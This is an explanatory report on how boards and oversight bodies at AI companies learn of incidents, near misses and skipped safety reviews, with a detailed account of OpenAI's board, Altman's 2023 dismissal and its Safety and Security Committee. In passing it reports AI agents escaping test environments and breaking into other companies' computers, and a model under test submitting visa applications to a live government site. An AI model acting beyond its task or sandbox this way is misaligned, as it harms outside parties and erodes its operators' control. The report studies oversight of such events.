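# What Boards and Oversight Bodies Learn About Incidents and Near Misses at AI Companies

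## Who oversees AI companies, and how information reaches them

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have boards of directors whose job includes checking the executives. OpenAI has also added a safety committee, and Anthropic has added a trust. Most members of these bodies do not work in the laboratories. When an AI system breaks into a computer outside its task, or a team skips a safety review to meet a launch date, they find out only if somebody tells them, usually an executive whose work they are there to check. Such break-ins happened in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from test environments and got into other companies' computers, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI.

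### What a board does, and why it depends on management

A board of directors sits at the top of a company, and in an ordinary company the shareholders elect it. The board approves the strategy and budget, and appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Under the corporate governance principles of the G20 and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, it also reviews how the company handles risk. The board leaves the day-to-day running of the company to management, meaning the chief executive and the other executives.

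Some directors are executives, while the rest are outside (or "non-executive") directors, who give the company only part of their time. Outside directors therefore depend on executives for information, as Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, and executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives do the risky work and know far more about it. In *How Boards Can Be Better*, Thomas and Bellin call the difference between what management knows and what it presents to the board "information asymmetry". The OECD accepts that outside directors typically lack the access to information that senior managers have. It suggests giving them direct contact with people such as the internal auditor or the chief risk officer, and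 outside advice at the company's expense.

Kirwan, Redmond and Brennan (2017), in *Information asymmetry is good for effective boards*, argue that the information gap between managers and outside directors is what makes those directors effective, though they grant that some failures happen because someone deliberately withholds information. They have a point, since a director who does not share the managers' assumptions will ask questions that no manager would think to ask. But the argument works best for matters already before the board, such as a budget or a merger, because directors cannot ask useful questions about a security breach if they don't know it happened.

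Boards delegate some of their work to committees, which are small groups of directors who follow one subject, such as audit, pay or risk, more closely than the full board can. Under the OECD principles, the whole board remains responsible for the decisions unless the law provides otherwise. The other directors therefore still need to hear what a committee learns, and each committee adds a point at which information can fail to reach them.

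### The kinds of oversight body

An oversight body is a board of directors, a board committee, or a group of trustees whose job is to check a company's management. Oversight bodies take several forms at AI companies, and many of these companies also have an internal group that resembles an oversight body but isn't one.

- A nonprofit board can control a business. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that develops and sells OpenAI's products; the directors of a charity, unlike those of a private company, may not take a share of the earnings, as an explainer from the Fletcher School notes.
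- A board committee works for the board that set it up. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board.
- A trust that elects directors stands outside the board and influences the company through appointments. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is the main example.
- The board of a subsidiary governs a company that another organisation controls. Under the OECD principles its members owe their loyalty to the subsidiary and all its shareholders, and not to the parent.
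- An internal management council consists of the company's own leaders and staff, who review risks and advise the executives. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council belong here. This is not independent oversight, because the members answer to the people they would have to check.

Counting a company's oversight bodies can overstate how much independent oversight it has, because the same people may sit on more than one. OpenAI Group has its own board, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the board's members were almost exactly the same as the Foundation's at the time of the restructuring that created it.

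Insiders also group these bodies together. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote an open letter to the SSC, the SAG and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed all three bodies as holding "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The distinction matters for tracing information, though not in everyday speech, because a warning sent to the SAG reaches management's advisers, while one sent to the SSC reaches directors.

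### Incidents, near misses and process failures

In July 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found no consensus on the definition of an AI incident and counted near misses as incidents. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* separates the two. It defines an incident as an event that leads to actual harm, for example to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property or the environment, and calls a potential danger a "hazard".

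Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, took a different approach in October 2026. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidelines for developers of the most advanced systems, focuses on loss of control. The guidelines define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the limits or human oversight its operator imposed, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

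Three plainer terms are enough for following events up to a board.

An *incident* is a failure of an AI system or its safeguards that results in harm or unauthorised access. For example, a company asks its coding agent to tidy a test database, and the agent finds a password in an old file and uses it to log in to a customer's payroll system.

A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but didn't, either because someone stopped it or by luck. For example, the same agent tries the same password but fails because the customer happened to change it the day before.

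A *process failure* occurs when someone skips, weakens or misreports a required safety step, such as a review or an approval. For example, a product manager might mark a security review as complete when the reviewer has read only half of the results. This is a process failure even if the model behaves well after release.

Some real events are hard to classify. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy would not load, the model found the real form on the State Department's live site and submitted it. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Because no harm was done, the case looks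 like an OECD hazard. Under the agencies' definition it is probably a control incident, since the model acted well outside its task. In the plainer terms above it comes closest to a near miss, although one could argue that filing false applications on a live government site is a kind of unauthorised access. A company that reports "incidents" to its board could include this case or leave it out in good faith.

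Process failures are the easiest of these events to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong. A skipped review with no consequences doesn't fit neatly into the OECD's scheme or the agencies'. But it gives directors some of the best evidence of whether the company follows its safeguards in practice.

### Five steps from an event to a board

An event becomes known to an oversight body in five steps:

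1. Someone notices it.
2. Someone classifies it: as an incident, a near miss, a process failure, or nothing much.
3. Staff escalate it, that is, pass it up to management.
4. Management reports it to the oversight body.
5. The members of that body understand it well enough to act.

A failure at any one of these five steps is enough to keep the body from learning of an event, so the whole chain can be unreliable even when each step is moderately reliable. If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, about 59 events in 100 would reach the body. At eight times in ten, about 33 would. These rates are only illustrative. Nobody has published the real ones, and a spectacular breach is surely more likely to get through than a quiet near miss.

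Incidents can be hard to notice because AI systems do a great deal that no person watches. NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review to catalogue gaps and barriers in monitoring AI systems after release, and recorded repeated calls for more guidance. Monitoring software can also fail or miss things, so NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to validate their monitors as well as run them. They also advise developers to open a channel for reports from affected outsiders. The victim may well be the first person to see that an agent has broken into a system. Inside the company, technical staff are usually the first to notice. Safety researchers "see risks before anyone else", according to Korbak and colleagues, but they are also the people furthest from the board.

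Once an event has been noticed, someone must decide how serious it is. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses in advance. But they also list severity scoring as an area for future work, so each company largely uses its own scale. The people who grade events may also have a stake in the result. Schuett observes that the researchers who evaluate a model are often the ones who built it. They want to release it and might play down a worrying result without quite meaning to.

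A low grade matters because it can put an event below the reporting threshold, the rule that decides which events must go further. GovAI recounts that when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, another technology company, Californian officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports. That threshold governs reports to the state and not to a board, but a badly placed internal threshold would likewise keep a serious event from the board, even if nobody tried to hide it.

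Escalation depends on a company's procedures and on its employees' willingness to speak up. Companies have disclosed different amounts about their procedures. OpenAI described incident plans with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff in a statement collected by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety practices. The institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. Willingness to speak up is harder to document. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs of power-seeking in a model, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for raising the concern. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak. Their letter gives one side of a dispute in which they have a stake, but the dismissals could have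 had this effect even if OpenAI did not intend it. Employees who cannot tell what conduct will get them fired have a reason to keep quiet about doubtful cases, which include most near misses.

At the fourth step, information passes from people who work for management to people who judge management. This step can fail without outright concealment, though concealment does happen. *A Theory of Board Control and Size* (2005), a mathematical model of how insiders and outside directors share decisions, concludes that neither group will choose to pass on everything it knows, because their interests differ. In practice, an executive can report a dozen near misses as "a few issues, now resolved", and every word may be true. The formal reporting line may also stop short of the board. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated developers' published safety policies on several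 criteria, including whether the company has an established system for reporting risk to senior management and the board. Microsoft's policy scored 25 percent on that criterion. It promises assessments of a model's capabilities to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, which takes the information only as far as management.

A report may not help directors if it arrives after the release it concerns, comes in a pack of several hundred pages, or uses language that only a machine-learning engineer could evaluate. Schuett notes that even specialists find the risks of advanced AI hard to assess, with little historical data and tests that may reveal little about behaviour in the real world. He also warns of "assurance fatigue", which sets in when a board receives many uncoordinated reports from different reviewers. The OECD asks that directors learn the shortcomings of any complex risk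 model the company relies on. This seems especially apt for AI evaluations, where a reassuring score can mean that the system is safe or that the test was weak.

### Authority and visibility

An oversight body needs both the authority to make decisions and visibility, meaning that information reaches it early and fully enough for it to act. Public descriptions of AI companies focus on authority, partly because charters and agreements specify it. Claims Journal (2026) reported that OpenAI's SSC has powers that could extend to halting a product release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, wrote more cautiously that the committee "supposedly has an effective approval right". Even if the committee has this power, it cannot stop a release over a failed test unless someone tells it about the failure.

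Authority can give an oversight body some visibility. If management needs a committee's consent to release a model, the committee can demand evidence before it answers. But this covers only the product up for release, at the time of release. The visa applications happened during testing, when there was nothing to approve. GovAI wants legal reporting rules to cover training, evaluation and internal use because serious failures can occur long before a launch, or when no launch is planned. A body whose power is limited to approving releases will hear of these failures only if another rule requires management to report them, or if an executive chooses to.

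Overseers can also know about a problem but lack the power to stop it. Members of a management council may learn of a breach within hours but only be able to recommend a response. Trustees whose power is to choose directors might receive a full account of the same breach but have no vote on what happens to the model.

An oversight body's charter can establish what it may decide, and a written reporting duty can establish what management must tell it. Finding out what management actually told it usually takes minutes, testimony or an investigation.

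## What OpenAI's directors were told in 2022 and 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Most of the staff demanded his return, and he was reinstated by the following Tuesday. The directors gave almost no examples at the time, but examples came out over the next two and a half years. They show in unusual detail what the directors of a leading AI company knew about it.

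The evidence varies in quality. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, first described specific episodes in May 2024, from memory, on the podcast The TED AI Show. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, reconstructed events from insiders' accounts for a book. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competitor, took the company to trial in spring 2026, and former directors and executives testified under oath, several in recorded depositions. The lawsuit also made a few internal documents public.

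Sworn testimony deserves more weight than a podcast interview, but few of these witnesses were neutral. Toner and Tasha McCauley, a fellow director, had tried to remove Altman and lost their own seats. Musk's lawyers offered Toner's deposition to support his case. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman told the directors the truth about any particular event.

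### Directors inside and outside the company

OpenAI's board had shrunk from nine members to six by the time of the dismissal. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. Toner, McCauley and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo were outside directors. When Toner says "the board" did not know something, she means the outside directors, since some of the directors who worked at the company did know.

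The nonprofit's directors were supposed to put its mission, that AI should benefit humanity, ahead of profit. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported McCauley's testimony that this arrangement depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. She said the directors came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner had made a similar point on the podcast, calling the chief executive the board's main source of information about the company.

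### What management left out

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said in 2024 that the outside directors learned of the launch on Twitter, and she repeated this under oath in her deposition. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported her saying that she had seen screenshots there and had not been surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Toner took this as a sign that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee him. Local News Matters (2026) linked her remark to the release of "ChatGPT-4", apparently confusing ChatGPT with GPT-4, the more capable model that followed it. Lopatto and the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, both linked it to ChatGPT.

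Other former directors support her account, making this the best supported of the episodes. Shivon Zilis, who was a director from 2020 to 2023, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is hardly independent of Musk, since she works for one of his companies and has four children with him. But she took no part in the dismissal and testified that she considered Altman a friend. McCauley also testified about the missing notice, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

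The usual defence of not telling the board about ChatGPT's launch is that nobody at OpenAI thought it would matter much. The Atlantic reported that staff internally called it a "low-key research preview". Andrew Mayne, who worked at OpenAI, has pointed out that customers had been able to use the underlying model, GPT-3.5, through the company's API since March 2022. On this view, the launch added a chat interface to an existing product, and a board does not need to be told about every change of that kind.

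An email from the lawsuit, part of which Willison (2026) published, complicates the defence. On 1 October 2022, about two months before ChatGPT's launch, Altman wrote to the board about plans to release a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He said OpenAI wanted to do this soon, before a competitor did, and that the board would discuss it further at its next meeting. So he did sometimes consult the board before releases, even for a model weaker than the one behind ChatGPT. But a company can switch off a chatbot, whereas it cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. Altman might reasonably have thought that only the decision about the downloadable model belonged with the directors.

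The defence explains why executives did not tell the board about ChatGPT's launch, but it does not show that the practice was sensible. If executives report only the launches they expect to be important, the board will not hear about the ones they underestimate, and OpenAI apparently underestimated ChatGPT badly. A rule requiring notice of every release to the general public would have covered ChatGPT however important executives expected it to be.

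Toner's second complaint was about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. She said on the podcast that Altman had not told the directors he owned the fund, although he regularly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. This is her recollection, and Hagey's reporting agrees with it. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through that reporting point by point, including Altman's explanation that he held the fund only temporarily and for tax reasons. That may well be true, but it would not explain why he failed to tell people who were relying on his independence. OpenAI ended his ownership in April 2024, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*.

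The board did hear about at least one other conflict of interest. Zilis testified that when OpenAI considered a large energy deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a stake, both men's interests were disclosed and neither voted. The disclosures meant she knew who stood to gain when she objected to the deal, which she called a major bet on a speculative technology, according to Local News Matters.

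### A safety review skipped in India

The third omission was about safety. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had set up a joint panel called the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review potentially risky models before users got them. In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India without the DSB's approval. It ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

This was clearly a process failure, and the evidence for it is good. Toner testified that she learned Microsoft had released a version without the panel's approval. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, also described the test under oath. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, wrote in a letter to Altman that Microsoft had at first denied the test, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

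According to Hagey, no executive told the outside directors. They found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting that had lasted about six hours without anyone raising the matter. That detail comes from unnamed insiders. If it is right, the board learned of the matter only because an employee happened to be in the same building as a director and chose to speak.

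Opinions differ on how much the skipped review mattered. Campbell testified that the model posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents for more powerful ones. thezvi thinks the consequences may have been permanent, because records of the early Bing chatbot's behaviour entered the data used to train later models, though this is speculative. Campbell's reasoning is enough to make the test a matter for the board, because directors have little reason to trust the review in high-stakes cases if a partner can bypass it without consequence in a low-stakes one.

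It is harder to say who was at fault for not telling the board, because Microsoft ran the test. thezvi writes that Altman "allowed" it, which suggests that he knew beforehand, but the public testimony does not establish when he found out. Once OpenAI's executives knew, however, they were responsible for telling their own board.

### Inaccurate accounts of safety reviews

Toner's most serious claim on the podcast was that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. As a result, she said, they could not know how well those processes worked or what might need to change. She gave no details then, but two episodes that fit her description later came out in Hagey's reporting and at the trial.

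In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book. Toner later learned that the DSB had approved only one. These details come from press reporting based on insiders, and Toner's general statement partly supports them. Altman may have made an innocent mistake, for instance by counting features that the DSB had discussed but not approved.

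Wrongly telling a board that the safety panel approved all three features is worse than telling it nothing, even if the mistake is innocent. Directors who have heard nothing about a safety review may ask about it, but they have no obvious reason to ask if they have heard that the panel approved everything. The mistake then goes uncorrected until somebody checks the approvals.

The second episode, in autumn 2023, concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. The three existing accounts of it are not fully consistent.

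- Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without a DSB review, and that Altman told the board it did not need one.
- Hagey reported that Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo could skip the DSB. The company's top lawyer denied having said so.
- Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had exempted a new model, and that this was untrue. She had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel at the time, as TechYes (2026) reported. According to AI Directory, she then made sure that the model went through the DSB anyway.

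Hagey and Murati seem to be describing the same conversation, so there is fairly good evidence that the false statement about the lawyers was made. It is much less clear whether the DSB ever reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. Toner's and Murati's testimony conflict if both meant a review of that model before release. Both could be right if the review came after the launch, or if Murati meant another model. AI Directory is a weak source for such an important detail. The panel's own log would presumably settle the question.

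Altman misled an executive in what he told Murati, but by Toner's account he told the board that no review was necessary, which could have been an honest judgement about a modest update. thezvi, a critic of Altman, thinks that skipping the review "was not crazy" but objects to the claim about the lawyers. If the directors believed that the legal department supported the exemption, they were relying on advice that nobody had given.

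David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that a nonprofit's board cannot accept a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and falsely tells others that it needed none, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, and his opinion rested on facts he had been asked to assume. His point still holds, because a board can tolerate a chief executive who misjudges some risks, but it needs a true account of which checks took place.

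Toner did not think highly of the checks. According to Lopatto, she testified that the DSB became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, and that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test them for safety. An accurate report that the panel had approved a feature would therefore have given the directors less information than it seemed to.

Altman's public answers have been more general than the accusations. At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told him that people he had done business with called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner said that Altman could always offer a harmless-sounding explanation for any single case, and that the directors lost confidence only as the cases accumulated. Her reasoning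 is sound up to a point, but once people distrust an executive, they tend to count ambiguous cases against him.

### A security breach that the board did hear about

Management did tell the directors about a security breach in early 2023, The New York Times reported in July 2024. A hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and taken details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives also told the staff at a meeting in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

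This is a press report from unnamed sources, and it leaves open how soon and how fully the directors heard. But it shows that OpenAI's executives could pass bad news to the board when they recognised it as bad news. Hacking is a familiar kind of emergency, and most executives know that directors expect to hear about it, whereas there is no similar custom of reporting a skipped review that harmed nobody. That could explain the different handling of the India test as much as any wish to conceal it.

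### Questions the directors did not ask

The directors were responsible for some of the gap. Nathan Labenz, a technology entrepreneur, joined the "red team" that OpenAI recruited in 2022 to look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4 before its release. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, published in the newsletter of his podcast, Cognitive Revolution, he wrote that the team had only about 30 members, that half of them were active, and that most had little skill at prompting a model. According to the essayist Gwern's summary, Labenz also observed that the board had not tried GPT-4 and did not know about its "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

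Labenz was recalling private conversations, and he may not have known what every director had seen. But a director who has never used a product can be poorly informed about it even if no executive lies to her. If the outside directors had used GPT-4 for a few hours, or called two or three of the testers, they would have learned things about its safeguards that management's summaries were unlikely to contain. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone would have stopped them.

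By Zilis's account, the directors were extremely concerned in late 2022 about the lack of notice before ChatGPT's release. They could appoint and dismiss the chief executive, so they could also have insisted on written notice of every release and every DSB decision. Toner said that they spent the following period trying to set up better structures and processes, but she did not say what resulted. A year later, she and Altman disagreed about whether GPT-4 Turbo had needed a review.

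In the directors' defence, asking questions only helps if the answers are reliable. Toner discovered the error about the three GPT-4 features by looking beyond what Altman had told the board. This gave her reason to check everything else he said, which no part-time director can do for long.

### How the executives' complaints reached the board

The information that led the directors to dismiss Altman reached them late, from other executives. Murati had complained to Altman about his management, and particularly about Brockman, who reported to her but went around her to Altman when they disagreed. According to Hagey's reporting, as thezvi summarises it, Altman responded by bringing the head of human resources to his one-to-one meetings with her until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. If this is accurate, Altman was discouraging one of the few people who could have given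 the directors an account of the company other than his own.

Sutskever was a director himself, but that evidently did not make it much easier for him to tell the rest of the board what he knew about Altman. He testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", according to the radio station 97.9 WEVE. According to Toner, two executives opened up to the outside directors only in October 2023, when they described a toxic atmosphere and said they had not felt comfortable speaking before.

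Sutskever then put his evidence in writing. In his deposition of 1 October 2025 (*Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*), he confirmed that he had sent a 52-page memo to the independent directors rather than the whole board, because he had been having the discussions with them. He later testified that he wrote it at the board's request. In the memo, he accused Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Fortune (2026). Hagey reported that Sutskever had collected dozens of examples, largely with screenshots from Murati.

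The memo gave the outside directors much better evidence than rumour, because they could read messages written at the time instead of relying on anyone's memory. But the examples came mostly from one executive's files, and another executive who already wanted Altman gone had selected them. The memo undoubtedly exists, but its accusations may not all have been fair, and the directors had little time to investigate them.

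The directors also believed Altman had lied about one of them. In October 2023, while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Toner co-wrote a paper on AI policy that touched on criticism of the company's safety record. Altman objected to the paper. According to Hagey, he then told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, though McCauley had not said this. Toner said on the podcast that the paper had nothing to do with Altman's dismissal, but that his attempt to push her out badly damaged the directors' trust in him. His alleged misstatement about McCauley was the easiest to check because the directors only had to talk to each other.

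### The dismissal and the WilmerHale review

Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. Toner said they told almost nobody except their lawyers in advance, because they expected him to do everything he could to undermine the board if he learned of the plan. Altman testified that the news completely shocked him. According to Lopatto, Altman told the directors that announcing his dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos, and they answered that it was too late to stop.

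Hagey reported that the directors stayed vague in public largely to protect Murati, and that they did not tell even her why they had fired Altman when they asked her to replace him. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification. In her testimony she called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" and said she had wanted him to remain chief executive because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever changed his mind as well and signed a letter supporting Altman's return. The directors had the authority to remove the chief executive and, by then, a good deal of evidence, but they could not use the evidence to persuade anyone without exposing the people who had supplied it.

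Toner and McCauley left the board after Altman's return, and a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. When The TED AI Show asked Altman in 2024 to respond to Toner's interview, Bret Taylor, the new chair, replied instead. He said he was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting the matter, and noted that more than 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. He also said the review had concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and business partners. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review also reported a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

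Taylor's reply is mostly compatible with Toner's account, though it is often taken as a rebuttal. Toner testified that there was no single cause and that the trouble was a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Directors can lose faith in a chief executive's reports about safety without believing that any product is dangerous. The finding does contradict the popular story that safety campaigners removed Altman to slow AI down, which thezvi also rejects.

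The number of employees who wanted Altman back is some evidence of his support inside the company, but not of the accuracy of what he told the board, because few of them could have known what he had told it. A finding about the directors' motives also does not establish whether their information was true. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The summary did not go through the disputed episodes one by one, and it left open how many of the three GPT-4 features the DSB had approved, when Altman learned of the test in India, and whether anyone reviewed GPT-4 Turbo before its release.

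## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: its powers and what it must be told

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) two months after the company published its summary of the WilmerHale review in March 2024. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May and named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. Altman had a seat on the body that would examine safety reviews, even though the previous directors had stopped trusting what he told them about those reviews.

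### From an advisory group to an independent committee

The first SSC could only advise. It had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards and send recommendations to the full board, which would decide what to adopt. Five senior employees also belonged to it: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June when he became a director, bringing the committee to ten members, six of whom worked for OpenAI.

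A committee with that membership could hardly act as a check on management, but it did let outside directors meet with the people who ran the safety work. A director could ask them about a test result, though they might have answered less candidly with Altman present.

That September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the board's SSC would become an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on, while Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer listed as members. The committee also gained the power, together with the full board, to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described this power as the SSC's own.

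With the employees gone, the committee needed another source of information, and OpenAI promised three. Company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. It would receive regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and on monitoring after release. It would also have regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. This contact is potentially the most useful because directors could hear from staff without an executive summarising for them, although management can still choose which staff attend.

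These promises are tied to releases or to regular dates. If an agent breaks out of its test environment during a training run, when no release is near, the SSC might hear about it in the next regular report. OpenAI did not say how often those reports come.

### The terms agreed with Delaware and California

In 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It had first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The nonprofit is a Delaware charity headquartered in California, so the attorneys general of both states could object to the reorganisation, and both negotiated conditions before agreeing not to. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries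 as "all of humanity". California's conditions are in a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

The two states obtained nearly the same terms for the SSC. It remains a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, outside the for-profit company, and oversees safety and security processes for developing and releasing models. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

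California's terms also include a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The state must receive a copy of that contract, and the Foundation must notify the state before materially changing the SSC's authority. Delaware similarly requires advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

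Under both sets of terms, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security issues. In its November 2025 update, Not For Private Gain noted that the attorneys general count every action and decision of the SSC's members as such an issue. This should help the committee when it demands a delay, because the directors may not weigh lost revenue against the delay. Not For Private Gain added in September 2026 that OpenAI had never publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell how far the approval right extends.

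The committee's strongest right to information belongs to its chair, Kolter. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He must also receive all the information the company's directors regularly get, and any further information they get about safety and security. But this right covers only what management tells the board, so if management doesn't tell the board about a breach, it doesn't entitle him to hear about it either.

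Under California's terms, the company must also give the Foundation free access to any research, models and employees the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The SSC could use this access to have engineers examine a suspicious result, or to try an unreleased model itself, which Nathan Labenz complained that the directors of 2022 never did with GPT-4.

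The states secured some information for themselves. The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its own voting rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Senior company executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office quarterly, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. Executives could mention an incident at these meetings, but the terms do not require anyone to report incidents to the state or to the SSC.

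Kolter testified in the Musk trial in May 2026 that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, as Not For Private Gain reported from the transcript. He said its requests for more data before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions, and he recalled no pushback. He was describing his own committee in a lawsuit against OpenAI, and he gave no dates or reasons, but this was sworn testimony about events he took part in. It suggests that the power to approve releases brings the SSC information at release time, but it is much weaker evidence about what the committee learns between releases.

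### Who sits on the committee

Paul Christiano is the SSC's newest known member. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the committee, and attend the company's board as a non-voting observer. The announcement is undated, but he was not among the ten directors that Not For Private Gain listed in September 2026, so he evidently joined later. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI act in line with human interests. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that evaluates advanced models.

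The other members are probably Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Kolter is still the chair. The other three were on OpenAI's September 2024 list and were still Foundation directors two years later, but boards can change committee members without announcing it. If all four are still members, Christiano's arrival gives the SSC a second machine-learning researcher, alongside a technology executive, a general and a lawyer. That should help the committee understand technical reports well enough to act on them.

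According to a footnote to the announcement, Christiano will recuse himself as a "Senior Technical Advisor" from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Senior Technical Advisor is his government title, so the footnote most naturally means that he will stay out of this work at CAISI but is free to do it for the SSC. The arrangement avoids a conflict of interest but has a drawback for the committee. CAISI's tests are a source of evidence that OpenAI's management does not control, and Christiano presumably cannot share the results with the SSC, so it will have to get them another way.

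Christiano's appointment also bears on a promise to Delaware and California that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides Kolter would serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026, no one besides Kolter did. Christiano seems to meet Delaware's version of the condition. California's version calls for a "current" Foundation director, which, read strictly, might mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025.

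In September 2026 D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sat on both boards, so they would have received the company's board papers without relying on Kolter's special right. The overlap also affects their independence, because they would have been checking a company they helped to run. D'Angelo has a commercial tie too, as chief executive of Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer.

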